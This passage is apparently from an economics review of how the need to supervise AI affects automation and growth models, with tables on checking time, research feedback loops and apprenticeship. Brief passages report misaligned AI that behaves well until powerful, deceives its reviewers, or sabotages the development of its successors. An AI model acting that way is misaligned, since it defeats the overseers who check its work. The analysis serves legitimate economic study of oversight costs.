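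According to Erdil and Besiroglu, all of this is likely to have the same effect in the CES model as a larger f. They find it "quite plausible" that explosive growth would not occur if misalignment left 25 per cent of tasks with people and σ were about 1/3. They regard both numbers as unfavourable to growth, but concede that alignment problems make 25 per cent less implausible. They judge alignment difficulties "unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability between 10 and 33 per cent. This probability is a judgement, because the formula gives the gain for each f but not how likely that f is.

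They use the same two numbers elsewhere in the paper to argue for explosive growth. If consumers insisted on human work for 25 per cent of tasks and σ were 1/3, AI would still raise output roughly tenfold, which they say would be explosive if it happened in less than a decade. The two passages are consistent only if alignment problems also slow the change. An 8-fold rise averages 52 per cent a year over five years and 23 per cent a year over ten.

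In the alignment argument, Erdil and Besiroglu write that f may well take values that are "rather small and would block explosive growth even with moderate values of σ". This contradicts the formula, in which a smaller f means that fewer tasks still need people, so output rises more. With f at 5 per cent and σ at 1/2, output rises 400-fold. The sentence makes sense if they meant large values of f, which also fits their next remark, that slow research could delay the fall in f.

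They also warn against treating alignment as independent of the other obstacles to explosive growth. In the arguments from regulation, human preferences and alignment, people keep some tasks, which limits growth much only if σ is low. If σ is high, all three arguments fail, so the chance that at least one of these obstacles blocks explosive growth is lower than if they were independent.

How much firms would hold back voluntarily depends partly on whether misaligned systems would deceive them. Many writers assume that a misaligned system would behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to. If so, firms would find it profitable to deploy, and only those that cared about safety would pay for extra precautions, a cost known as the alignment tax. Erdil and Besiroglu think the evidence for this assumption is too weak to take it for granted. If systems instead fail early and visibly,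 firms keep f high out of self-interest, without government coordination.

### Supervised tasks and tasks done by hand

Treating a supervised task as one that AI cannot do at all overstates the loss, because checking usually takes less time than doing the work. Erdil and Besiroglu do not calculate the difference, but an extension of their formula can. Let people do a fraction h of all tasks by hand and supervise AI on a fraction s. Both groups need people, so f = h + s. Each unit of a supervised task takes a fraction v of the human time it took before, and the AI's own work is free. If people divide their time in the best way, output rises by a factor of

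[h + s × v^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

A supervised task therefore holds back output as much as v^(1−σ) of a task done by hand. With v at 0.1 and σ at 1/3, which is the value of σ used throughout the table, that is about 0.22 of a task.

| By hand (h) | Supervised (s) | AI alone (1 − f) | Human time per check (v) | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 75% | – | 8-fold |
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 0.5 | 16-fold |
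| 0% | 25% | 75% | 0.1 | 80-fold |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.6-fold |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.1 | 3.8-fold |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.1 | 10-fold |

When checks are quick, the automation share alone is a poor guide to output. Suppose a quarter of tasks need supervision, each check takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, and the remaining tasks are fully automated. Output rises 80-fold, compared with 8-fold if people had to do that quarter by hand. If people do a quarter of the tasks by hand and must also supervise all the others, the gain falls from 8-fold to 3.8-fold. An economy in which every task is supervised has an automation share of zero but can still produce ten times as much as before.

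When every task needs a check, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/v, whatever σ is. The best way to raise that limit is to reduce v. If the system is unreliable but not deceptive, and firms check only one piece of work in ten, v falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the limit rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. If the system may be deceptive, v may have to stay at 0.1.

Firms can also reduce checking time by reorganising work. Suppose they group the supervised tasks into chains of four and check only the final result of each chain, and this takes as long as checking one task did before. Human time per unit of output then falls to a quarter, and the 10-fold gain becomes 40-fold, as long as the single check still catches enough errors.

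Demirer and colleagues connect their model of chains to the whole economy in a similar way. Within each firm, the steps come in fixed proportions, so no firm can substitute time spent managing AI for manual work. Under some further assumptions, however, the firms together behave like a CES economy with three inputs (labour that manages AI, manual labour, and capital) and an elasticity of substitution below 1. How firms organise their work affects the parameters of this economy, so a forecast that holds them fixed could miss the gains from longer chains.

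### What the formula leaves out

Assuming infinite machine input overstates the gains most when f is small. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never adds more than nine times the old input to any task, output can rise at most about 10-fold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce, though they expected more and better chips to raise that number.

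*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines this limit more closely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. In the paper's model, tasks are complements and the stock of capital is finite. Automation makes labour less scarce up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the economy has too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people and machines become interchangeable at the margin and wages fall to the return on a machine.

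Suppose that machines can do nine times as much work as the whole human workforce. When people have 10 per cent of the tasks, every task gets ten times its old input and output rises 10-fold. Automating the rest then adds nothing until there are more machines. The infinite-input formula would give 100-fold at σ = 1/2. In the alignment case, with f at 25 per cent and σ at 1/3, output rises 6.9-fold, close to the formula's 8-fold, because human time is the scarcer input. The formula is therefore a better approximation for economies that need a lot of human work.

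Korinek and Suh show that output stays between two paths, one on which the capital stock never changes and one on which it adjusts immediately to each advance in automation. How far the real economy falls short of the second path depends on how quickly it builds machines.

The right value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a survey of American estimates for capital and labour, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. They say σ would have to be below about 1/3 to prevent massive gains, and that such a value may be outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti's baseline is 0.3, which is below that threshold. With f at 10 per cent, the gain is 27-fold at σ = 0.3, 66-fold at 0.45, and about 50 million-fold at 0.87. No economy could build enough machines for a 50 million-fold gain, so the formula is of little use when σ is close to 1.

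A single σ may be too simple as well. *GATE* (2025), a model that combines AI development with economic growth, also uses one constant for how human and AI work complement each other. Its documentation calls this "quite simplified" and says the real pattern is probably richer and changes over time. Checking could be an example, since human reviewers become easier to replace once firms trust automated checks.

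The 25 per cent value for f in the alignment case is an illustration. Erdil and Besiroglu admit they have no good information about what value is plausible. They suggest reading f as the fraction of tasks for which AI costs as much as a person or more, and say that nothing in this argument implies it should be below 25 per cent. On that reading, the cost of AI should include the cost of overseeing it, and f depends on each firm's break-even condition.

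That condition changes as the economy grows. If machines are abundant and human work is the bottleneck, wages rise with output. Suppose wages rise 8-fold in the decision-letter example, with an error rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, while the loss from an undetected error stays at $5,000. A letter written by a person now costs $800 and one written by supervised AI costs $303, but one written by unchecked AI still costs $252, so the firm stops checking and f falls. If the loss rises along with wages, the firm keeps checking. Models that hold f fixed can therefore overstate how long supervision holds back output, especially where the harm from errors does not grow with incomes.

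The formula also omits the harm AI could do. Jones warns that complementarity can bring the dangers of AI sooner even as it delays the benefits, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. A misaligned system could do similar damage without a human attacker. An economy that reduced f by checking AI's work less might produce more in most years but suffer a very large loss in a single year.

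### Whether partial automation is enough

Growth could be explosive for a while even if people keep many tasks. The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests this with Tom Davidson's 2023 model. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can perform depends on the computing power used in the largest training run so far, adjusted for better algorithms. The original version eventually reaches full automation, but the post permanently caps the share of tasks AI can perform and reports how fast world output grows.

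| Highest possible automation share | Peak growth per year | How long growth stays above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | without end |
| 95% | 71% | about 47 years |
| 90% | 60% | about 34 years |
| 80% | 44% | about 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | about 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | about 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | never above 10% |

The boom begins in 2037 or 2038 in most of these runs, and in 2044 with a ceiling of 40 per cent. Those dates depend on the model's assumptions about computing, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Growth passes 30 per cent with a ceiling of 80 per cent but not with one of 60 per cent. To prevent explosive growth in this model, supervision would have to keep somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent of tasks with people. The 25 per cent in the alignment case falls inside that range.

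The boom is temporary if AI cannot automate every task. Once AI has taken over all the tasks it can, growth eventually falls to the rate of the slowest-improving task. The need for supervision could therefore allow several years of extraordinary growth and still determine how fast the economy grows afterwards.

The post also models a version without a ceiling, in which some tasks need far more computing power than the rest. Peak growth is at least 35 per cent a year in every reported case, including one in which half the tasks need a billion times more computing power and full automation comes 41 years after growth first exceeds 10 per cent. In some of these runs, growth peaks before automation is complete because the last tasks are automated too slowly to produce the final burst of growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's example.

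The simulations treat every task as either automated or not, so they leave out the gains from AI work that people can check quickly. If people could supervise AI on the remaining 40 per cent of tasks in a tenth of the time those tasks used to take, the economy would gain much more than the row for 60 per cent suggests. The post emphasises that growth depends on what firms deploy rather than on what AI can do. If AI could do 95 per cent of tasks but firms trusted it with only 40 per cent, the economy would stay near the lower row.

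*Weak point in most important century full automation* offers a more radical reply, that automation need not be widespread. The essay suggests that extreme automation of a few activities could be enough, such as designing better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Each would help to produce more of the others. The essay acknowledges that it does not explain how every activity in such a loop could avoid human bottlenecks. Avoiding them is difficult if the systems need supervision, because a person who has to approve each new robot design limits how fast the whole loop can run.

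If the loop did work, its effects might show up first in physical quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if measured world output did not, because prices would still reflect the scarcity of human work.

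## Models of long-run growth: when the automation share changes the rate

An 8-fold rise in output ends once AI has taken over the tasks it can do. The automation share changes the growth rate itself only if part of the extra output goes into producing the next increase, through investment in machines or spending on research. Economists disagree mainly about research. In one published simulation, automated research leads to unlimited growth within six years. In another, output is only 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040.

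### Investing in machines

In Zeira's model, long-run growth in output per person is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α reflects the automation share. Output per person grows at g plus α times the growth rate of machines per person. If people invest a constant share of their income, machines per person eventually grow at the same rate as output per person, so growth equals g + α × growth, which rearranges to g/(1 − α).

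A supervised task does not add to α, because investment can multiply the machines but not the people who check them. Suppose g is 1 per cent, machines do a third of all tasks, and AI takes over another sixth. If nobody has to check the new work, growth rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent. If each check takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, growth stays at 1.5 per cent. Output still ends up about 78 per cent higher, a gain that an extra half a percentage point of growth would take more than a century to match. This example extends the model of Aghion and colleagues, who do not consider supervised tasks.

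The formula assumes σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the share of spending on automated tasks shrinks, so each new machine adds less to growth. If automation stops at some fixed share, growth falls back towards g, which is 1 per cent in the example.

Growth can stay higher if automation never stops. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. In the long run, automation alone raises output by 2 per cent a year. Although the automation share approaches 100 per cent, the owners of machines earn only about a third of all income, because the few remaining human tasks become expensive.

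### Investing in research

A new idea can make every worker and machine more productive at once, but ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between these effects. A 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by r per cent. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti take a value of one third from work by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, if the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by a third of a per cent a year.

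In Aghion and colleagues' model, a one-time automation of some research tasks has only a level effect when σ is below 1, because human researchers are still scarce. Continuing automation raises the growth rate. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining research tasks every year and σ is 0.5. Researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as increasing their number by 2 per cent a year. Together with the 1 per cent annual growth in their actual number, this triples the growth rate of technology, from a third of a per cent to 1 per cent a year.

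If machines do all the research, better technology raises output, the extra output funds more research machines, and these improve technology further. Aghion and colleagues show that if r is above 1, this feedback loop speeds up growth so much that output becomes infinite in a finite time, which they call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

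With σ = 1, the loop can keep accelerating growth even if people still do some tasks. Suppose machines do a share m of research and a share α of production. If technology improves by 1 per cent, output rises by 1/(1 − α) per cent once investment has caught up. Research machines increase in the same proportion and improve technology by a further m × r/(1 − α) per cent. If that is more than 1 per cent, each round of improvement is larger than the last. When machines do the same share of production and research, this happens if the share is above 75 per cent for r = 1/3, or above 40 per cent for r = 1.5.

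### A threshold of 13 per cent

The threshold can be much lower if progress in one kind of research makes other kinds more productive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors linked in this way. Better software, for example, can help engineers design chips, which then run more software. The model also includes the loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. They call growth "explosive" when the growth rate itself keeps rising, so an economy can meet their condition long before it grows by 30 per cent a year.

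If machines take over the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of 8 per cent is enough to double the growth rate, and 13 per cent makes growth explosive. Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, which reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 per cent automated.

A simplified network shows how the threshold can be so low. If every technology makes automated researchers more productive in the same proportion, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the returns in all sectors, so a threshold of 13 per cent means the returns add up to about 7.7. Growth rises steeply as the automation share nears the threshold. It is about 1.5 times as fast as with no automation when the share is 5 per cent, 2.4 times at 8 per cent and 11 times at 12 per cent.

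In the simplified network, a research task that AI performs and a person checks would not count towards the 13 per cent if the check always took the same amount of human time. Supervised AI would then give a one-time increase in research without strengthening the feedback loop. If AI also made checking faster, the task would count in part. For example, if each 1 per cent improvement in AI shortened the check by half a per cent, the task would count as half an automated one. An economy that automated 9 per cent of tasks and used supervised AI for another 10 per cent would then pass the threshold. These are inferences from the structure of the model, and Davidson and colleagues do not draw them.

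If checking never became faster, supervision would prevent accelerating growth only if it kept people in more than 87 per cent of tasks, which seems unlikely. But this calculation assumes that tasks are not strong complements. With σ below 1, a fixed automation share, however large, cannot sustain accelerating growth, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit research. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A permanent requirement for human checks would stop the automation share from rising, so that condition would not be met.

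Estimates of r are higher for AI software alone than for the economy as a whole. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their model.

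With σ = 1 and only the software loop operating, the threshold would be 1/r, or between 53 and 83 per cent of software research tasks. Human checks could then prevent a runaway loop by keeping people in between 17 and 47 per cent of those tasks. Anthropic reported, in a figure cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI completed 26 per cent of its research work with only high-level human supervision. That figure does not show how much human time the supervision takes, so it is not enough to tell how close any laboratory is to the threshold.

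### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on past automation. In their model, new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Research uses the same inputs as other production, so automating production automates research too. Their simulations come from a January 2026 draft marked "very preliminary", which sets σ at 0.5 instead of the 0.3 they use elsewhere.

Growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. Output per person is 4 per cent above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above by 2060. If AI gave research productivity a one-time boost of 25 per cent, beyond what past automation implies, the gain after 20 years would be 22 per cent instead of 4. Charles Jones considers faster growth "distinctly possible", although American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

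Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the distant future. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, or if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. But if people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people become more productive at those tasks. For the next 75 years, output per person is almost the same in all three cases.

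A task that always needs the same amount of checking would have the same long-run effect as one that machines can never do, though output would be higher when growth slowed. The more such tasks there were, the sooner growth would slow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means the human share shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year. At that pace, it would reach 10 per cent around 2060 and 3 per cent around 2130, or somewhat earlier if automation sped up as it does in the simulations. Growth could therefore slow within a working lifetime if 10 per cent of tasks needed supervision, but supervising 3 per cent might have no visible effect this century.

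### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, leaves out the feedback loop and asks how much faster research could go on a fixed budget. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are, and how strongly the tasks complement one another. In his main example, σ is 0.5, and machines do half the tasks and account for a third of research spending.

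If machines became infinitely productive at the research tasks they already do, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, because the rest need equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, research would be 1.44 times as fast. Automating tasks that people now do would have a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of these tasks, research would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 per cent, it would be 225 times as fast. Even with infinitely productive machines, making research ten times as fast would require automating about half of them.

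Benjamin Jones cites his earlier study with Ahmadpoor to support a σ of about 0.5. The study estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but it varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so it may be a poor guide to AI. Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which fields where progress remains slow will hold back the economy even if AI greatly accelerates research in others.

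He discusses supervision briefly. Where a single mistake can ruin a project, he expects researchers to add verification tasks, which people, AI or both could do. AI that can verify its own work may then be critical for extending automation and reducing the need for costly human checks.

In his model, if σ is 0.5, a supervised task holds back research √v times as much as a task done by hand. If AI took over every human research task, all machine work were free, and each check took a tenth of the time the task took before, research could go about 22 times as fast. If each check took half the time, research could go only 4.5 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration is therefore possible even if people check everything, as long as each check takes less than about 22 per cent of the original time.

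This calculation assumes that the laboratory can spend its whole budget hiring reviewers at today's wages. If the number of qualified people cannot grow, the gain falls from 22-fold to 15-fold when a check takes a tenth of the time, and from 4.5-fold to 3-fold when it takes half.

### Why the forecasts differ

Benjamin Jones's model cannot produce an explosion, because progress does not feed back into the research budget or the capabilities of the machines. The other two models do include feedback, and in both it can be strong enough for growth to accelerate without limit. Jones and Tonetti summarise its strength in a number, Φ, which has to exceed 1. In their baseline it is 1.40. They estimate the time until output becomes infinite as

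1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

This gives 178 years if growth starts at 1.4 per cent a year. A technology that initially grew by 40 per cent a year would need only about six years at the same Φ. Much of the difference in timing may therefore come from whether the forecast starts with the whole American economy or with AI, a fast-moving technology. Davidson and colleagues also assume full automation of software research in their simulation, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model automation spreads only as machines become cheaper than workers.

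The forecast is slow because better machines add less to total output when tasks are complements, and in the baseline machines earn only about 37 per cent of income. Low returns to research are not the cause. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes machines about 2 per cent more productive at their tasks, which is slightly above the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite for AI software.

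The elasticity of substitution, σ, could change whether growth explodes and when. If σ were 0.3 and Jones and Tonetti's other parameters stayed the same, Φ would fall to about 0.92, and growth would settle at a constant rate instead of exploding. If σ were above 0.82, Φ would become infinite and the explosion would come much sooner. A full recalculation would change other parameters too, so these figures indicate only how sensitive the model is to σ.

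The models also count automation differently. Jones and Tonetti classify 81 per cent of tasks as already automated, and growth has not exploded, so the 13 per cent threshold presumably refers to tasks that people do today. A survey that found 13 per cent of research tasks automated would be of little use for judging either model unless it counted from the same starting point as that model.

### Human reviewers in an automated laboratory

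Automated research could quickly grow beyond what people can review. Leading AI developers currently employ thousands of people, but Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's software research, r is 1.5, and doubling the amount of research doubles the rate of progress. The first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. The table compares a laboratory that checks nothing with one where a fixed number of people check every result and the time per check never falls.

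| Doubling of software efficiency | No human checks | Every result checked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Second | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Third | 0.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Fourth | 0.5 years | 4.0 years |
| Total | 2.9 years | 9.1 years |

Without checks, each doubling of software efficiency gives the laboratory more capable researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. But if reviewers must approve the results, better AI only lengthens the queue of unchecked work. The reviewers approve the same amount every year while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Hiring more reviewers increases progress only in proportion to the hiring. If the laboratory expanded its review staff by 20 per cent a year, software efficiency could grow by about 30 per cent a year without accelerating.

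Faster checking could restore the feedback loop. With r at 1.5, each 1 per cent improvement in software would have to reduce human checking time by more than two thirds of a per cent. Sampling and AI reviewers might achieve this for a system that is only unreliable, but perhaps not for one that might deceive its reviewers, so whether progress accelerates could depend on the risk of deception.

Checking only some of the work raises the limit. Suppose people check a tenth of research tasks, each check takes a tenth of the original time, and σ is 0.5. A fixed number of people could then support about 1,000 times the original research effort, compared with 10 times if they had to check every task. This supervision would eventually stop the acceleration, but AI could become far more capable first.

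Human review also slows research. If a research cycle takes ten days of AI work and two days of human review, making the AI ten times faster shortens the cycle from twelve days to three. Progress is then four times as fast, and no increase in AI speed can make it more than six times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's Law. The two days of review take up a sixth of the original cycle but two thirds of the shorter one, so the reward for skipping review grows as the AI gets faster.

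Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to find problems in it. A misaligned system they miss could sabotage the development of its successors. A laboratory that skips review to move faster could therefore pass an undetected fault on to the systems that do its later research.

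## Models in which partial automation lowers output or growth

In the growth models covered so far, supervision makes AI less valuable, but the economy still produces more with AI than it would without it. In three other models, AI can leave output or growth lower than it would be without AI, which is suppression in the strong sense, even though the AI works as intended. Two of these models explain why firms would still adopt AI, and the third assumes that they do.

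### Novices who learn from worse experts

Junior staff often learn a trade by doing routine work next to someone experienced. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds a growth model on this kind of apprenticeship. People work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert combines her own skill with routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. The skill is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, so a novice can acquire it only by working alongside someone who has it.

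Growth comes from selection among the experts. Suppose each expert needs 1.7 novices. The economy has as many novices as experts, so only the best 59 per cent of experts find enough novices to work, and they train the whole next generation. The skills of the others die out. Average skill therefore rises every generation, and in the long run output is multiplied each period by

(N − I)^θ

where N is the number of routine tasks in a project, I is the number that machines do, and θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

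If AI takes over more of the routine tasks, so that each expert needs only 1.2 novices, every novice still has a job and a chance to practise, but 83 per cent of experts now take part in training. Some novices who would have learned from an excellent expert learn from a mediocre one instead and later pass on mediocre skills, which slows growth.

In Ide's illustrative example, N is 2.7, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. The share of routine tasks that machines do rises from 37 to 56 per cent. Output jumps at once, partly because machines do the tasks better and partly because the freed novices allow more experts to work. If a period lasts ten years, as the discount factor suggests, growth then falls from 2.7 to 0.9 per cent a year.

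| Years after the new automation | Output compared with the path without it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 10 | 41% higher |
| 20 | 19% higher |
| 30 | about the same |
| 50 | 30% lower |

Experts adopt the machines because they gain immediately, while much of the loss falls on later generations. A novice might be willing to pay a top expert for a training place, but she has no savings, and banks will not lend against skills they cannot verify or repossess, so the most she can offer is to work for free. Once a machine is worth more to the expert than her free labour, the expert stops offering the place, even if the training was worth more than the machine. Automation then reduces the total value of present and future income if people give enough weight to the future. In the example, discounted output is about 17 per cent lower, even before subtracting the cost of the extra machines.

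These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size. The basic model also leaves out research, which drives growth in most of the models in the previous section. In an extension, each expert also tries ν new ideas, and the growth factor becomes ((N − I)(1 + ν))^θ. If AI let experts try two ideas instead of one, growth would rise despite the loss of training places, because 1.2 × 3 is more than 1.7 × 2. Ide derives this formula for an economy growing at a steady rate but does not prove that the economy reaches that state.

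Growth could also recover if experts with fewer novices taught each of them better. For example, growth would be slightly faster than before if the share of novices who picked up their mentor's skill rose from 65 to 95 per cent.

There is some evidence that a first job has lasting effects. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers years later. The evidence on AI is weaker. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged, but such studies do not yet show where the displaced juniors go. If they find equally good mentors elsewhere, this mechanism does not operate.

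### Which tasks teach

At the claims firm, a trainee probably learns little by arranging payments but a lot by estimating repairs next to a senior adjuster. Ide extends the model to allow for this difference. Automating tasks from which trainees learn nothing raises output without slowing growth, and can speed growth if it frees some of the experts' time. Growth slows when the automated tasks are ones through which trainees gain expertise, unless something else makes up for the lost training.

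Suppose that novices learn nothing from 0.2 of the 1.7 units of work they do in each project, and the other values stay the same. Growth starts at 2.0 per cent a year. It stays there if AI takes over only those 0.2 units, but falls to 0.9 per cent if AI takes over 0.5 units. A rising automation share can therefore leave growth unchanged at first and lower it later, and the share alone does not show which stage an economy has reached.

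Oversight costs could lead firms to automate the tasks that are cheapest to check first. This would be harmless if those tasks also taught workers the least. But an expert may find a task easy to check because she has done it hundreds of times, and a novice may need that same practice.

### Experts' supervision time

Experts supervise both novices and machines, so automation can also change how many projects an expert can run. If AI needs less of her attention than novices do, she can run more projects and might train more novices in total. Ide calls this the scale effect. If a project takes M units of an expert's time, she can run 1/M projects and so trains (N − I)/M novices, which replaces N − I in the growth formula.

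Suppose a senior adjuster at the claims firm has 40 hours a week for supervision. Each claim has ten one-hour tasks, and supervising a novice on one task takes her half an hour. The table shows how many full-time novices she can train.

| Her time per AI task | AI does four of the ten tasks | AI does six of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 0.8 |

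When supervision times simply add up, as they do here, further automation never lets her supervise more novices, even if AI needs no attention. The scale effect can raise growth only if AI needs much less attention than novices do and handing tasks to AI also makes the novices' remaining tasks quicker to supervise, perhaps because the case files are cleaner.

Novices lose more training when AI needs close checking. In the last row, checking AI takes as long as supervising a novice, and the adjuster supervises fewer than one novice. If every expert were in her position, some novices would have no mentor, and growth from this source would stop. Ide assumes that AI always needs less supervision than a novice, so this row is the limiting case.

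The need to check AI's work could also raise growth. In Ide's model, technologies that create valuable new tasks for novices raise growth, because the best experts then train more people. Checking AI's work alongside an expert might be one of these tasks. The firm would pay for the checking, but novices would still learn on the job. Ide does not model this possibility, which depends on whether people learn as much from checking work as from doing it.

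### Relying on scarce AI capital

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, find a fall in output that is unrelated to training. Their model of the American economy treats AI as a type of capital, measured mainly by the computing hardware it runs on, and combines it with a bundle of skilled labour and ordinary equipment. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and this bundle, which makes them complements, and give AI a weight of 2.4 per cent.

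They then double AI's weight to 4.8 per cent, which they describe as AI performing more tasks or chief executives promoting wider adoption. Output falls sharply at first and settles 1.87 per cent below its old level, although the stock of AI capital eventually grows by 81 per cent. The economy now depends more on an input it has little of, and investment shifts from ordinary equipment to AI hardware, which wears out faster.

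The effect of increasing AI's weight depends on how scarce AI capital is. If the economy has a tenth as much AI capital as it has of the bundle, measured in the model's units, doubling AI's weight reduces their combined output by about 6 per cent. If it has ten times as much, the same change raises their combined output by about 5 per cent. The result therefore depends partly on how AI capital is measured.

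Cheaper AI can reverse the fall. Halving the price of AI capital raises output by 1 per cent if the weight stays the same, and leaves it almost unchanged if the weight also doubles. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024. At that rate the price halves in a little over two years, though the economy would need longer to build up its stock of AI capital.

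This result is weak as a prediction because AI's weight rises by assumption, and the model doesn't explain why firms would adopt AI that lowers their output. The result fits firms that adopt AI because of a mandate or fashion better than firms that adopt it to save money.

The scarce input in this model is hardware, not human reviewers. A push to use AI everywhere could also cause a shortage of reviewers, which cheaper chips would not fix. Baumol's cost disease would keep making reviewers more expensive unless the checks became faster.

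### Replacing workers too early

*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) shows why a firm might adopt AI that lowers output. In its model, one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. The firm has a fixed stock of capital, which it can use with workers or, thanks to AI, without them. Once AI's productivity passes a threshold, the firm replaces its workers, which raises its profit but lowers total output.

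Suppose the firm produces 100 units with its workers and pays them 40, which leaves 60 for profit and the cost of capital. It gains from replacing the workers as soon as the machines can produce more than 60 units without them. Output then falls from 100 to about 60, because the workers have no other employer. As AI improves further, output recovers and passes its old level once the machines can produce more than 100.

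The result also requires that people would rather not work than accept very low pay. If they would work for any wage, the firm could cut their pay and keep them. Other employers could prevent the fall in output by hiring the displaced workers. New investment could also prevent it, because the extra capital would let the firm produce more. Barkan considers a fixed capital stock reasonable only if AI improves much faster than firms can build machines. He presents the model as a counterexample to a common assumption rather than a description of a real economy.

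Automation can also reduce later output by reducing saving. In models by Sachs and Kotlikoff, which Ide summarises, automation lowers the wages of young workers, who do the economy's saving, so later generations have less capital. The gains from automation are still large enough that transfers between generations could leave everyone better off. Output can also fall because of weak consumer demand, if income moves from workers who spend it to owners who already have most of what they want. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, considers the conditions necessary for this too extreme to be likely.

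### Whether oversight only delays the gains

The three models suggest that the effect of delaying automation depends on what the automation would have done. If oversight merely delays the gains from AI, an economy that adopts AI cautiously eventually catches up with one that adopts it quickly, and loses only the extra output it would have had in the meantime.

| Model | What falls | What can reverse the fall | Role of human checkers |
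|---|---|---|---|
| Ide | Growth rate, after an initial rise in output | More novices for the best experts, better teaching, or more new ideas | Experts' supervision time affects how many novices they train |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | Level of output | Cheaper AI capital | None |
| Barkan | Level of output | More productive AI | None |

In Barkan's model, the cost of oversight could make the fall in output smaller. If checking the machines cost the firm in the example 10 units, the firm would wait to replace its workers until the machines could produce 70 units, and output would then fall by 30 units instead of 40. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, an economy could avoid much of the loss by waiting for AI capital to get cheaper before relying on it more heavily.

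In Ide's model, a delay can have permanent benefits. If oversight costs postpone the new automation in the example by ten years, output during that decade is 41 per cent lower than with immediate adoption. But the best experts train more novices for another decade, so output in every later decade is 19 per cent higher. If the postponed automation affects only tasks from which novices learn nothing, the delay has no such benefit and only postpones the gains.

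## Calibrated estimates: putting numbers on the profitable share

The models so far show what follows from a given automation share. To estimate what AI will add over the next few years, economists usually turn to a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving per task × labour's share of costs

Suppose AI could do 20 per cent of an economy's tasks, and firms would profit from using it on a quarter of those, or 5 per cent of all tasks. If AI cuts the labour cost of each affected task by 30 per cent, and labour makes up 60 per cent of all costs, total factor productivity rises by 0.9 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1 per cent a year.

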